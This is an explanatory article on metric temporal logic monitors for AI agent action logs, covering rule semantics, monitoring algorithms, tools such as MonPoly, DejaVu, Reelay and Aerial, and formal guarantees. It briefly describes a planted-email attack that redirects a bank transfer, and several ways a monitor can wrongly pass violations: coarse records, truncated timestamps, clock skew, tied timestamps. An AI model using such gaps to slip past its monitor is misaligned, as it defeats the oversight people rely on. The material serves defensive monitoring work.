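# Metric temporal logic monitoring of AI agent action logs, and whether it tolerates late or reordered records

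## What does a rule such as "approval within ten seconds before credential use" say?

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for rules about the order of events and the time between them. A monitor is a program that reads timestamped records of what a system did and reports, event by event, whether such a rule held. Computer scientists have applied these monitors to mobile-phone data and banking policies, and more recently to AI agents, which are language models that act through other software.

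An agent's action records may reach a monitor late, out of order or never, and the clocks that timestamp them may disagree. To work out how much of a rule the monitor can still check under those conditions, we first need to know exactly what the rule means when nothing has gone wrong.

### An agent and its log

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool-using agent as a model that chooses which of a set of programs to call, with what arguments and in what order. Each request, or tool call, may read a mailbox, delete a file or use a credential, which is a password, key or token that opens a protected service. The software around the model records each call, and other events such as a person's approval, in the action log. The monitor's verdicts depend only on this log, not on the model's internal reasoning.

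Many safeguards for agents inspect one call at a time, for example by refusing transfers above some amount or calls to tools missing from a list. Kekatos and colleagues argue that the harm is rarely visible in a single call. They give an example of two banking runs that can't be told apart by looking at the transfer alone. Both runs consist of the same three calls: read the inbox, get the transaction history, and send money. In the legitimate run, the payee's account number comes from the transaction history, but in the attacked run it appears only in the text of an email that the attacker planted.

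Elapsed time can matter in the same way. The same paper has a rule that allows a data export only within 24 hours after consent, and tests it on a small log written for the purpose. The rule allowed an export 12 hours after consent but rejected an identical one 48 hours after that consent. It allowed a later export because new consent had been given ten hours earlier. "Approval within ten seconds before credential use" has the same form, with a window of ten seconds instead of 24 hours.

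### Where the time bounds come from

MTL grew out of linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Alur and Henzinger (1990), in *Real-Time Logics*, observed that the older logic can express only qualitative timing requirements. For example, "every use is eventually followed by a release" is true even if the release happens a year later. Their standard example of a requirement it cannot express is bounded response, where every state of one kind must be followed by a state of another kind within one unit of time. They attached a time to every state in the sequence to give such requirements a meaning.

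In a 1990 paper on MTL, Koymans put the time bound on the operator itself, so that "eventually" becomes "eventually, within this interval". Alur and Henzinger's treatment of MTL includes operators for the past, which suit a rule about approvals because the approval comes before the use. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) calls MTL "the de facto timed extension" of linear temporal logic.

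### Traces and operators

A trace is the sequence of events in the order they happened. Its positions are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each position i has a finite set of events and a timestamp τᵢ. Timestamps never decrease, and they eventually exceed any bound.

Papers differ in how they define timestamps. *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective* (Basin, Krstić and colleagues) uses whole numbers and lets different positions share a timestamp. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) uses rational numbers and requires each timestamp to be greater than the one before. The definitions below allow both fractions and ties because real logs contain both.

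Most rules can be written with four operators. In each, the interval [a,b] limits the time between the current position i and some other position j.

| Formula | True at position i when | In words, for [0,10] seconds |
|---|---|---|
| once[a,b] φ | for some j ≤ i, φ is true at j and a ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b | φ was true at some point in the last ten seconds, the present included |
| φ since[a,b] ψ | for some j ≤ i, ψ is true at j, a ≤ τᵢ − τⱼ ≤ b, and φ is true at every k with j < k ≤ i | ψ was true at most ten seconds ago, and φ has been true at every later position up to and including this one |
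| eventually[a,b] φ | for some j ≥ i, φ is true at j and a ≤ τⱼ − τᵢ ≤ b | φ is true now or will be within ten seconds |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | for some j ≥ i, ψ is true at j, a ≤ τⱼ − τᵢ ≤ b, and φ is true at every k with i ≤ k < j | ψ is true now or will be within ten seconds, and φ is true at every position before that |

Replacing a square bracket with a round one changes "at most" to "less than", or "at least" to "more than". "Once" is "since" with a left side that is always true, and "eventually" is "until" with a left side that is always true. "Always φ" means φ is true at the current position and every later one.

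Amara and colleagues use a strict "until", which, unlike the one in the table, skips the present position. Suppose a trace begins with event a at time 3, b at time 4 and c at time 7. At the first position, "b until[2,5] c" is true in the strict sense, because c comes four time units later and b is true at the only position in between. It is false by the table's definition, which also requires b to be true at the first position. The choice matters when a log puts a use and a release at the same position, because a strict "eventually" ignores the release.

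### Three rules and one log

For a credential c, three rules will do as examples:

- Rule 1: always, use(c) implies once[0,10] approve(c).
- Rule 2: always, use(c) implies (not revoke(c)) since[0,10] approve(c).
- Rule 3: always, use(c) implies eventually[0,10] release(c).

Rule 1 requires an approval at most ten seconds before each use. Rule 2 also requires that no revocation has come since that approval. Rule 3 requires the agent to give up the credential at most ten seconds after each use. Each rule is an implication with a use on its left side, and an implication is true wherever its left side is false, so only a use can break these rules.

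The letter c stands for any credential, and the approval has to name the same credential as the use. MTL has no variables, so this goes beyond it. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds variables and quantifiers, and each rule then begins "always, for every c". If c is replaced by one fixed credential k, all three rules are ordinary MTL.

Rule 1 has a direct precedent in *Policy Monitoring in First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Basin, Klaedtke and Müller, which formalises a company policy that an accountant may publish a business report only if the accountant's manager approved it at most ten time units earlier. The paper also contains the pattern behind Rule 2. It treats a person as an accountant at every position where "not finish since start" is true, meaning that a start event has occurred and no finish event has followed it. Likewise, an approval becomes valid at an "approve" event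 and stays valid until a "revoke" event.

Suppose now that the trace for credential k consists of six events, with times in seconds:

| Event time | Event | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | approve(k) | | | |
| 107 | use(k) | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| 108 | revoke(k) | | | |
| 109 | use(k) | satisfied | violated | violated |
| 112.5 | use(k) | violated | violated | satisfied |
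| 121 | release(k) | | | |

Rule 1 depends only on the approval's age, which is 7 seconds at the use at 107, 9 seconds at 109 and 12.5 seconds at 112.5, so only the last use violates it. Rule 2 also allows the use at 107, but the use at 109 violates it because the approval was revoked at 108. The use at 112.5 violates Rule 2 because the approval is both too old and revoked. A new approval at 108.5 would have made the use at 109 comply with Rule 2, since the temporal operator accepts any approval in the window that no revocation has followed.

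Rule 3 nearly reverses the verdicts. The release comes 14, 12 and 8.5 seconds after the three uses, so only the last use satisfies the rule. Each use does not need its own release, so a single release at time 116 would have satisfied the rule for all three. Unlike the other two rules, Rule 3 depends on events after the use, so at time 107 nobody can yet tell whether the agent will comply.

### What the English leaves open

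The formulas settle several questions that the English phrase leaves open, most obviously whether an approval exactly ten seconds before the credential use counts. Under Rule 1 it does, because the square bracket includes the bound. Kekatos and colleagues describe their consent rule as requiring a consent "less than 24 h old", but the formula they ran has the interval [0,24], which also accepts a consent exactly 24 hours old. Their log has no export made exactly 24 hours after consent, so the mismatch never affects a result.

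Fractions of a second can cause a related error. In the report policy, Basin and colleagues write "at most 10" as [0,11), which is the same as [0,10] when all timestamps are whole numbers. On a log with fractional timestamps, [0,11) would allow a use 10.9 seconds after its approval. A logger that cuts off fractions causes the same error by recording an approval at 100.0 and a use at 110.9 as 100 and 110, so the use passes Rule 1. If the interval includes zero, an approval at the same instant as the use is enough. A designer who wants the approval to be strictly earlier has to write (0,10].

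Tied timestamps are more troublesome. The log format of MonPoly, a tool that checks logs against MFOTL formulas, distinguishes two cases that a timestamp alone cannot. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) explain in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* that events at the same position are unordered, whereas events at different positions are ordered even if they share a timestamp, perhaps based on additional information.

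Under Rule 2, the verdict can depend on how records with equal timestamps are assigned to positions. Suppose a revocation and a use both have the timestamp 108. If they share a position, the use fails, because "since" requires "not revoke" at the current position too. The use also fails if the revocation has the earlier position, but passes if the use comes first. A revocation that shares a position with the approval has no effect, because the condition on revocations begins only after the approval. The formula gives one answer for each of these cases, though anyone who asks for "approval with no revocation since" probably has no view on them. Basin and colleagues avoid this problem in their own policy by assuming that the start and finish of a state never share a position, "since their ordering would then be unclear".

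Rule 1 allows an approval to be reused. The approval at 100 covers the uses at 107 and 109, and it would cover any number of others before 110. For single-use approvals, one can also require that "(not use(c)) since approve(c)" was true at the previous position. This means that no other use lies between the latest earlier approval and the present use, so the use at 109 in the example log would be a violation. This version still misses duplicate uses at the same position, because MFOTL treats the events at one position as a set and counts identical uses as one.

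The last gap in Rules 1 and 2 is that the approval names only a credential, so permission to read one file with k is also permission to delete a thousand files with k. The report policy is stricter because the approval must name the report, and the approver must be the accountant's manager when approving it, though not necessarily when it is published.

A monitor can accept an approval for one action as approval for another if the log records too little about each. Kekatos and colleagues converted a recorded attack for a monitor, reducing four tool calls to two records, an approval and a destructive action (a deletion), which carry only the run number. Their general rule therefore passes the deletion, whatever the approval was for. For stricter rules, they propose binding each approval to the exact payee and amount, and giving every record twelve fields, including the actor, object, recipient,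 session and approval identifier. With such fields, a version of Rule 1 could require the approval and the credential use to match on purpose and session as well as on the credential.

### Event time and arrival time

The verdicts in the table are based on event time, which is when the event happened according to its source. Each record also has an arrival time, which is when it reaches the monitor. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time, stress that a timestamp alone does not show which of the two it is. The twelve-field record format has a single timestamp field, so whoever fills it in has to decide which time to record.

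Lateness is arrival time minus event time, and L will stand for an assumed upper bound on it. Basin and colleagues keep the word "trace" for input whose order matches the order in which the events happened, and they call any other input "observations". An action log may fall short of a trace, or of a complete and correct one, in several ways:

- A late record reaches the monitor some time after its event: the revocation at 108 might arrive at 111, with a lateness of three seconds and a perfectly correct event time.
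- Reordered records arrive in a different sequence from their events, as when the use at 109 overtakes that revocation; if every record had the same delay, all would be late and none reordered.
- A lost record never arrives, and without a bound such as L the monitor has no way to tell it from one that is merely very late.
- A wrongly timestamped record carries a false event time, however promptly it arrives: if the revocation service's clock runs two seconds fast, the revocation bears the time 110 and the use at 109 appears to satisfy Rule 2.

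## How is a monitor for such rules built?

Assuming for now that every record arrives, in the order of the events and with the right time, a monitor for Rule 1 or Rule 2 is a short program that reads each record once. For each part of the formula, it stores a little information about the past and updates it with every record.

### A small state for every subformula

For a fixed credential k, Rule 1 requires "use(k) implies once[0,10] approve(k)" at every position. The smaller formulas in this implication are approve(k), once[0,10] approve(k), and use(k). The monitor evaluates them from the inside out, since the truth of each depends only on the formulas inside it and on the past. "Always" needs no state because the monitor evaluates the implication at every position and reports the positions where it is false.

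A temporal operator without time bounds needs only one bit of memory. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true at the previous position, so the monitor only stores its previous answer. *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Basin, Bhatt and Traytel) credits this method to Havelund and Roşu, whose monitor stores the truth values of all subformulas at the two latest positions. Its memory grows with the length of the formula but not with the length of the log.

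With a time bound, one bit is too little. It can record that an approval has occurred, but not whether that was 7 or 12.5 seconds ago. The obvious remedy is to store the times in a queue:

```
once[a,b] φ            state: a queue Q of times, empty at the start

for each position, with time t:
    if φ is true: add t to the back of Q
    while Q is not empty and t − front(Q) > b:
        remove the front of Q
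    answer true if Q is not empty and t − front(Q) ≥ a,
    otherwise answer false
```

The times run from oldest to newest, so the expired ones are always at the front. After the loop, the front holds the oldest time still inside the window. If that time is younger than a, so are all the later ones, so a single comparison gives the answer.

"Since" needs one more line, in which a failure of the left-hand condition clears the queue:

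```
φ since[a,b] ψ         state: a queue Q of times, empty at the start

for each position, with time t:
    if φ is false: empty Q
    if ψ is true: add t to the back of Q
    remove expired times and answer as for once[a,b]
```

Each time in this queue belongs to an occurrence of ψ after which φ has held without a break. When φ fails, none of these times qualifies any more. The order of the first two steps matters because swapping them would make a revocation wrongly delete an approval at the same position.

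On the example log, the two queues develop like this:

| Record | Queue for Rule 1 | Queue for Rule 2 | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 approve(k) | 100 | 100 | | |
| 107 use(k) | 100 | 100 | satisfied | satisfied |
| 108 revoke(k) | 100 | empty | | |
| 109 use(k) | 100 | empty | satisfied | violated |
| 112.5 use(k) | empty | empty | violated | violated |
| 121 release(k) | empty | empty | | |

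These verdicts match the ones derived from the definitions. The approval expires at 110 but stays in the first queue until 112.5, because the program does nothing between records. The delay is harmless here because no verdict is due between those two times.

For each of these two rules, the monitor can store only the time of the latest approval instead of a queue. Both windows start at zero, so if any approval is recent enough, the latest one is. This doesn't work for a window such as [5,10]. An approval from seven seconds ago counts now, and one from a second ago will count in four seconds, so the monitor has to keep both.

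### Marking future times

*Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (Ulus, 2019) describes a monitor that marks in advance the times at which "once[0,10] approve(k)" will be true, rather than queueing approval times and searching backwards at each use. The approval at 100 marks the interval from 100 to 110. In general, when φ holds at time t, the monitor adds the interval [t+a, t+b] to a set, and "once[a,b] φ" is true at a later position exactly when the current time lies in that set. For "since", the monitor also erases the marks when the left-hand condition fails. The revocation at 108 therefore leaves Rule 2 with an empty set, while Rule 1 still has the interval from 108 to 110.

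The advantage shows when approvals are frequent. A thousand approvals within one second produce overlapping intervals, which the monitor merges into one. The disadvantage appears when a rule's window is narrow and far in the past. If a rule depends on what happened exactly 600 time units ago, each occurrence marks a single future instant, and the monitor can't merge separate instants.

Ulus implemented the design in a tool called Reelay. It gives each subformula a node with its own state and connects the nodes in a network, which is the "sequential network" of the paper's title. Each record passes through the network once, from the innermost formulas to the whole rule.

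Reelay keeps each input field at its last value until a later message changes it (Ulus, 2026, *Reelay*). This suits a door that stays open, the paper's example, but an approval is over in an instant. Whoever converts the agent's log therefore has to switch the approval field off straight afterwards. Otherwise the approval counts as still going on, and the ten seconds never start to run. Reelay also requires every timestamp to be later than the one before, so records with equal timestamps have to be merged first, which loses the order that decided some verdicts under Rule 2.

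### Rules about what comes next

Rule 3 allows ten seconds for the release, so the monitor can't evaluate the use at 107 on arrival and puts it in a waiting queue. The uses at 109 and 112.5 join it. The release at 121 lets the monitor evaluate all three at once. The release is too late for the first two uses but in time for the third.

The violation by the use at 107 is certain as soon as event time has passed 117. A time of exactly 117 isn't late enough, because the window includes its upper bound and another record with the same timestamp might still contain the release. Since records arrive in order, any record later than 117 is enough to confirm the violation, but the first such record in this log comes at 121. If no records had arrived after 112.5, the monitor would never have reported a result for three uses. One remedy is to send the monitor records that contain only the time. Reelay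 has a mode in which messages come at fixed intervals, and an empty message means only that one more interval has passed.

A favourable verdict can come sooner, as a release at 116 would have settled all three uses at that time. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel define the future reach of a formula as the furthest ahead that an event can affect its truth. For Rule 3, this is ten seconds. When one future operator contains another, their upper bounds add up, so "p until[0,5] (q until[2,6] r)" has a reach of 11. MonPoly computes its delay from the intervals in the formula, and the result may be longer than necessary. In their survey of the MonPoly tools, Basin and colleagues say that it eventually reports every violation, though not always at the first record that proves it.

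Ulus left future operators out of Reelay. He argues that they force a monitor either to track a possibly exponential number of futures or to delay its output, and that a delayed answer has no practical value when a system must react immediately. This argument is convincing for a check meant to stop a credential use, but less so for Rule 3, where a delay is unavoidable.

One can, however, rewrite Rule 3 as a rule about the past that raises an alarm when the time runs out: "always, not ((not release(k)) since(10,∞) use(k))". This version is violated whenever a use happened more than ten seconds ago and no release has followed. Ulus's benchmark formulas contain the same pattern. But on the example log, a monitor that evaluates this version only when a record arrives finds no violation. When the record at 112.5 arrives, the oldest use is 5.5 seconds old. The next record is the release at 121,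 which clears the queue before any use can count as overdue.

A record containing only the time 118 would reveal the violation. So would Reelay's dense-time mode, which evaluates the whole interval between two records and would show the rule broken from just after 117 until the release. Ulus notes that monitors that evaluate a formula only at the recorded instants can miss what happens between them. Even then, the rewritten rule gives less detail than the original. It identifies a period when some use was overdue, so the violations by the uses at 107 and 109 merge into one.

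### Tables for many credentials

An agent may hold many credentials, and the monitor has to match each use of a credential with an approval of that credential. MonPoly does this by storing tables instead of truth values. The simple monitor stores whether "approve(k)" is true, while MonPoly stores all values of c for which "approve(c)" is true.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the method with a formula of exactly the same shape as Rule 1, though with a window of three time units. With the window changed to ten seconds, MonPoly goes through these steps at each position:

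1. List the credentials approved at this position.
2. Take the stored table of approvals, which has one row per credential with the time of its latest approval. Delete the rows older than ten seconds, and those of credentials that step 1 has just listed. Then add the new approvals with the current time.
3. Read off the credentials in the table. These are the ones for which "once[0,10] approve(c)" is true.
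4. List the credentials used at this position.
5. Strike out of that list every credential found in step 3, and report whatever remains as a violation.

Suppose the example log also has an approval of a second credential, m, at 106, and the agent uses both k and m at 112.5. Before that position, the table holds k with time 100 and m with time 106. Step 2 deletes the row for k because it is now 12.5 seconds old, so step 3 finds only m. Subtracting m from the list of used credentials leaves k, which the monitor outputs. For Rule 2, the monitor also deletes the rows of all revoked credentials before it adds new approvals. This applies the "empty Q" line of the pseudocode to one credential at a time.

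Every event in these rules names its credential, so one can also split the log by credential and run several monitors in parallel. Basin and colleagues built such a system on Apache Flink, a stream-processing platform, and ran both MonPoly and DejaVu in it.

### Why some negations have infinitely many answers

The steps above compute the violations of Rule 1 rather than the cases where it holds, because no table can list all of those cases. The rule holds for every credential that the agent isn't using, and so for every possible string except a few. The violations are always among the credentials used at the current position.

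The same difficulty arises wherever a formula contains "not". If a record approves only k, then "approve(c)" has one answer and "not approve(c)" has infinitely many. But "use(c) and not approve(c)" is harmless, because the monitor can start from the list of used credentials and delete from it. MonPoly therefore accepts only formulas of a certain form, often called the monitorable fragment, which guarantees a finite table for every subformula. In the same way, database languages restrict queries to "safe" ones. The main conditions concern the variables that no quantifier binds:

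- In "α and not β", every variable of β must also occur in α. A negation standing alone may have no variables.
- In "α or β", both sides must have the same variables. Otherwise a value that satisfies one side would go with any value at all of the missing variable.
- In "α since β" and "α until β", every variable of α must also occur in β. This holds for negated left sides too, such as "not revoke(c)".
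- "Until" and "eventually" must have a finite upper time bound. Without one, the monitor might have to wait for ever, and no finite log could violate a rule such as "every use is eventually followed by a release".

All three example rules meet these conditions once the monitor has negated them, but it is easy to write a sensible rule that does not. An example is "running(s) and (holds(s,c) since issue(c))", which describes a running session s that has held a credential c ever since c was issued. The variable s is missing from "issue(c)". At the position where c is issued, "since" puts no condition on s yet, so the part in brackets is true of every conceivable session. The complete formula has finitely many answers because of "running(s)", but MonPoly works from the inside out and would first need an infinite table for the part in brackets.

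A person can often rewrite such a formula by hand, but risks changing its meaning. Basin and colleagues describe a tool by Raszyk that rewrites it automatically. For a formula of this shape, the tool produces three alternatives, one for each place the relevant values of s could come from.

MonPoly's original algorithm, described in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008), placed fewer restrictions on rules. It represented sets of values with finite automata, small machines that read an encoded value and accept or reject it. An automaton can accept infinitely many values, so the algorithm did not need to restrict negation. A version called MonPoly-Reg still works this way, but it handles only integers.

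### Sets of values as decision diagrams

DejaVu avoids the problem by using a different representation. In *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, Havelund, Peled and Ulus number the values in the order they first appear. With three binary digits, the first credential becomes 000, the second 001 and the third 010. A set of credentials is then a yes-or-no function of the digits. For example, the function for the set containing the first and third credentials returns yes when the first and last digits are both 0.

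A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a function as a graph. Each node tests one digit, and every path ends in 1 if the input is in the set or 0 if it isn't. The graph stores identical parts only once and skips digits that don't affect the result, such as the middle digit in this example, so a large set may need only a few nodes.

To negate a formula, DejaVu swaps the two endings. The result is correct even for values that have never appeared, as long as at least one code is unused, because the unused codes stand for all those values. Suppose eight credentials have appeared, the log has an approval for each, and three digits are available. Three digits give only eight codes, so none is left unused, and DejaVu would evaluate "Some credential has never had an approval" as false, although infinitely many possible credentials have never had one. DejaVu avoids this by starting with a generous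 number of digits, such as twenty for about a million values, and it can add more during a run.

The numbering lets DejaVu check whether two values are equal, but not which is larger, and Havelund and colleagues say they have no efficient way to compare sizes. DejaVu is therefore a poor fit for a rule that a payment must stay below the approved amount, while MonPoly can filter its tables by such comparisons. DejaVu also has only past operators, so it can't check Rule 3 as written.

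Where DejaVu applies, it can be much faster than MonPoly. One of the rules that Havelund and colleagues tested allows a user to access a file only while logged in and while the file is open. On a log of 1.1 million events, MonPoly took over 16 hours and DejaVu took 37 seconds. But for a rule about the order in which items leave a queue, MonPoly was slightly faster on 5,051 events, and on 10,101 events it finished in 19 minutes, whereas DejaVu stopped with an error.

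The 16 hours are little guide to how MonPoly would perform on Rule 1. The test logs were designed to make the monitors store a lot of data, so they began with a long run of logins and file openings, and the tested rules had no time limits that would have let the monitors discard any of it. Under Rule 1, MonPoly's table holds at most the credentials approved in the last ten seconds.

The first version of DejaVu could not have checked that rule because it did not support time bounds. Havelund and Peled (2020) added them in *First-Order Timed Runtime Verification Using BDDs*.

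### How much a monitor has to remember

A monitor may run for months, so its memory must not grow with the log. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel call a monitor trace-length independent if the memory it needs for the verdict at position i doesn't depend on i. Such a monitor can still need more memory during busy periods. They define the event rate as the number of positions that share one timestamp, and they call a monitor event-rate independent if its memory doesn't depend on that number either. If timestamps are in whole seconds and a thousand agents write to the same log, the event rate can be large, and it may well be largest when something has gone wrong.

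For Rules 1 and 2 with one fixed credential, the single stored time is enough at any event rate. For Rule 3, the waiting queue grows with every use. If there are 50,000 uses in ten seconds and no release, the queue holds 50,000 entries. An upper limit on the event rate also limits the queue, so the monitor is trace-length independent but not event-rate independent. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel argue that no monitor can be event-rate independent if it handles future operators and gives a true-or-false verdict for every position in order.

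They therefore changed what the monitor outputs. Their tool, Aerial, builds on an idea from *Monitoring Algorithms for Metric Temporal Logic Specifications* (Thati and Roşu, 2003) for monitoring long executions without storing them. Instead of times, the monitor stores a truth value for each version of the window, from once[0,10] and once[0,9] down to once[0,0]. At 107, seven seconds after the previous record, "once[0,10] approve(k)" is true if there is an approval now or if "once[0,3] approve(k)" was true at 100. The second condition holds, so the use passes.

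This requires whole-number timestamps, because otherwise the number of possible windows is infinite. To handle the use at 112.5, the monitor would have to count in half-seconds, which would raise the number of windows from 11 to 21. Counting in milliseconds would raise it to 10,001.

For future operators, Aerial stores an expression in place of a truth value that is still missing. After the use at 107, it records that the verdict will be the value of "eventually[0,9] release(k)" at the record for 108. If two uses at separate positions both had the timestamp 107, their verdicts would depend on the same expression. Aerial would then output an equivalence verdict, meaning that the second use has the same verdict as the first, and delete the second from memory. The number of different expressions depends only on the formula, so the store can't grow with the event rate. However, the number of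 digits Aerial needs to identify a position among those with the same timestamp grows logarithmically with the event rate, which is why the paper calls the tool "almost" event-rate independent.

In exchange, Aerial does not report a plain verdict for every record in log order. An auditor who wants to know which of 50,000 uses broke Rule 3 may get one "violated" and 49,999 statements that a use has the same verdict as an earlier one. Someone has to store and resolve these statements, though this can be done on disk, outside the monitor. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel reply that many users only want to know whether a violation exists, or where the first one is. Aerial always keeps the earliest of several equivalent positions, so the first violation gets a plain verdict.

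One experiment compared Aerial with MonPoly on four formulas with future operators, using random logs with 100 timestamps and an average of 100 to 100,000 positions per timestamp. The memory use of MonPoly, and of a version of Aerial without equivalence verdicts, rose in proportion to the event rate. With equivalence verdicts, Aerial's memory use stayed almost constant. The savings mattered little in this test, since the graphs end at 60 megabytes, but the formulas reached at most 11 time units ahead. With a one-hour window, the same kind of queue would be hundreds of times longer. The experiment also matters because the theoretical guarantee is weak, with a bound on Aerial's memory that is doubly exponential in the number of subformulas, counting every shortened window separately.

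Basin and colleagues describe Hydra, a later tool that reads the same log at several places at once. One reader looks ahead for releases while another follows and processes the uses, so the monitor doesn't have to store what it can read again. Hydra gives ordinary verdicts in order, but the part of the log between the first reader and the last must stay available. Many agent logs are files anyway, so this requirement may be easier to accommodate than Aerial's unusual output.

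Hydra and Aerial handle only fixed propositions such as "use(k)". Once rules contain variables, no general guarantee of this kind is possible. Basin and colleagues give the example "once p(x)", where any value seen so far may come up again, so in the worst case the monitor needs memory proportional to the size of the log. *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties*, a paper on DejaVu, draws the same contrast between fixed memory for propositions and potentially unbounded memory for data.

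The time limit keeps Rule 1's table from growing indefinitely. If Rule 2 had no limit and required only that no revocation had followed the approval, every approved credential would stay in the table until someone revoked it. HashMon, a variant of MonPoly, makes the entries smaller by replacing long strings with short random codes. *BDDs on the run* describes how DejaVu discards values that can no longer affect a verdict. Neither method would remove an approval that never expires.

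### Running time

The designs described so far compare as follows:

| Tool | State for each subformula | Values in events | Rule 3 as written |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonPoly | table of values, with times where needed | yes, with arithmetic and comparisons of size | yes |
| DejaVu | binary decision diagram | yes, compared for equality | no |
| Reelay | set of marked future times, with decision diagrams for data | strings, compared for equality | no |
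| Aerial | truth value or pending expression for every shortened window | no | yes, for one fixed credential |

All four expect records in order, unlike POLIMON and TimelyMon, which Basin and colleagues built for input that arrives out of order.

Ulus timed three of the tools on formulas without data, and chose some of the cases to bring out the weakness of each design. These are the total times in seconds for logs of one million records:

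| Temporal operator tested | Aerial | MonPoly | Reelay |
|---|---|---|---|
| p since[3,6] q, within a longer rule | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| p since[300,600] q, within the same rule | 315.6 | 2.9 | 0.26 |
| p since[1,6] q, with q frequent | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.37 |
| p since[1,600] q, with q frequent | 401.8 | 36.8 | 0.37 |
| once[6,6] q, with q frequent | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.39 |
| once[600,600] q, with q frequent | 294.0 | 15.3 | 10.5 |

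Aerial slows down as the window gets longer, as expected of a monitor that updates a separate entry for each shortened window. MonPoly handles a long window well until q becomes frequent, because it stores every occurrence of q in the window. Reelay merges its marks and stays fast with long windows and frequent q, but not in the last case, where each q marks a single instant 600 units ahead.

Ulus developed Reelay and, to his credit, included a case designed to defeat it. He attributes the ten- to fifteenfold gap between Reelay and MonPoly on the first rule mostly to implementation, since Reelay is written in C++ and the other two tools in OCaml. The growth down each column is therefore a better guide to the designs than the differences across a row.

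Monitoring takes more computation when a rule combines data with time bounds. In *Reelay*, Ulus tested a timed version of the file-access rule with three increasingly large time bounds. DejaVu took 14 microseconds per record with the smallest bound and 99 with the next, and it did not finish with the largest. Reelay took between 5 and 7 microseconds per record with all three. At that speed, monitoring a thousand records a second would use less than one per cent of a processor's time.

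## What does a monitor's verdict guarantee?

The monitors compared above differ in speed and memory, but they should identify the same uses as violations when given the same rule and log. For monitors that receive every event in order, Amara and colleagues define the two properties that make a verdict trustworthy.

A monitor is sound if, whenever it reports a violation after reading a finite part of a trace, every infinite continuation of that part breaks the rule, and whenever it reports satisfaction, every continuation obeys it. A complete monitor reports a violation after some finite part of every trace that breaks the rule (violation-completeness) and reports satisfaction after some finite part of every trace that obeys it (satisfaction-completeness). Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone, because a program that never outputs anything is sound, and one that reports a violation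 at every record is violation-complete.

The completeness definition covers only traces whose timestamps eventually pass every bound. Suppose the records after the use at 107 had timestamps 108, 108.5, 108.75 and so on, each gap half the last. Time would never reach 109, so the ten seconds in Rule 3 would never run out and no monitor could report the missing release. Amara and colleagues exclude such traces because no real system can produce them.

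"After some finite part" sets no deadline, so MonPoly can be violation-complete even though it reports some violations later than necessary.

### A verdict as soon as the outcome is certain

A stricter requirement is that the monitor gives its verdict as soon as all continuations lead to the same one. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a function with three values. It returns "satisfied" if every continuation of what the monitor has seen satisfies the rule, "violated" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

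The function takes both the events and the current time as inputs. *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) also states that the monitor needs the time elapsed since the last event. In one of Grosen and colleagues' examples, a rule requires an event *a* within the first ten time units and forbids *b* during the first twenty. If *a* occurs at time 3 and another event occurs at time 7, the verdict is "unknown" at time 7 and "satisfied" at time 22, although nothing else has happened.

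A monitor can easily meet this stricter requirement for each of the three credential rules on its own, since Rules 1 and 2 depend only on the past and Rule 3 depends on nothing more than ten seconds ahead.

Other formulas are harder, such as "always (p and eventually not p)", an example from Basin and colleagues' work on out-of-order streams. This formula requires p to be true at every position and false at some position. No trace can satisfy it, so a monitor that met the stricter requirement would report a violation before any events occurred. An ordinary monitor evaluates the parts of the formula on the events it has received, so it reports the violation only when p first becomes false. If p stays true forever, it never reports a violation, because "eventually not p" always remains possible.

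Real policies can contain such contradictions too. Suppose one team writes Rule 3, and another adds a rule that nobody may release a credential within twenty seconds of its use. Once the agent uses k at 107, it can't comply with both rules. But a monitor that checks each rule separately reports nothing until a release comes too early or the ten seconds run out.

### Why no MTL monitor can always be that prompt

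Basin and colleagues show that this weakness is unavoidable for MTL as a whole. Their argument uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any trace makes a given formula true.

No monitor that accepts every MTL formula can be sound and also always give its verdict as soon as every possible continuation of the trace leads to the same one. Such a monitor could decide whether any MTL formula φ is satisfiable, which no program can do. To test φ, we would start the monitor on φ and input only that the trace has a first position at time 0, not what happened there. Every trace that begins at time 0 is still possible. If φ is unsatisfiable, all of these traces violate it, so the monitor must output "violated" in its first step. If φ is satisfiable, at least one of these traces satisfies it, so a sound monitor can't output "violated" in that step.

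Whether MTL satisfiability is decidable depends on which operators and time intervals the logic allows, and on whether traces are finite. *Partially Punctual Metric Temporal Logic is Decidable* (2014) credits Alur and Henzinger with the proof that satisfiability is undecidable for MTL with both "until" and "since". They also proved it decidable for a fragment called MITL, which excludes intervals consisting of a single point, such as [5,5]. *On the decidability and complexity of Metric Temporal Logic over finite words* shows that satisfiability is decidable over finite traces for formulas with only future operators, although the computation required can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Over infinite traces, satisfiability for the same future-only logic is undecidable.

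None of the example rules contains a single-point interval, so for one fixed credential, a designer can check in advance whether a set of such rules is contradictory. The check has to include "eventually use(k)", because an agent that never uses the credential complies with both conflicting release rules. Grosen and colleagues also prove that their three-valued function is computable for MITL formulas with future operators, which include Rule 3 and the rule that conflicts with it.

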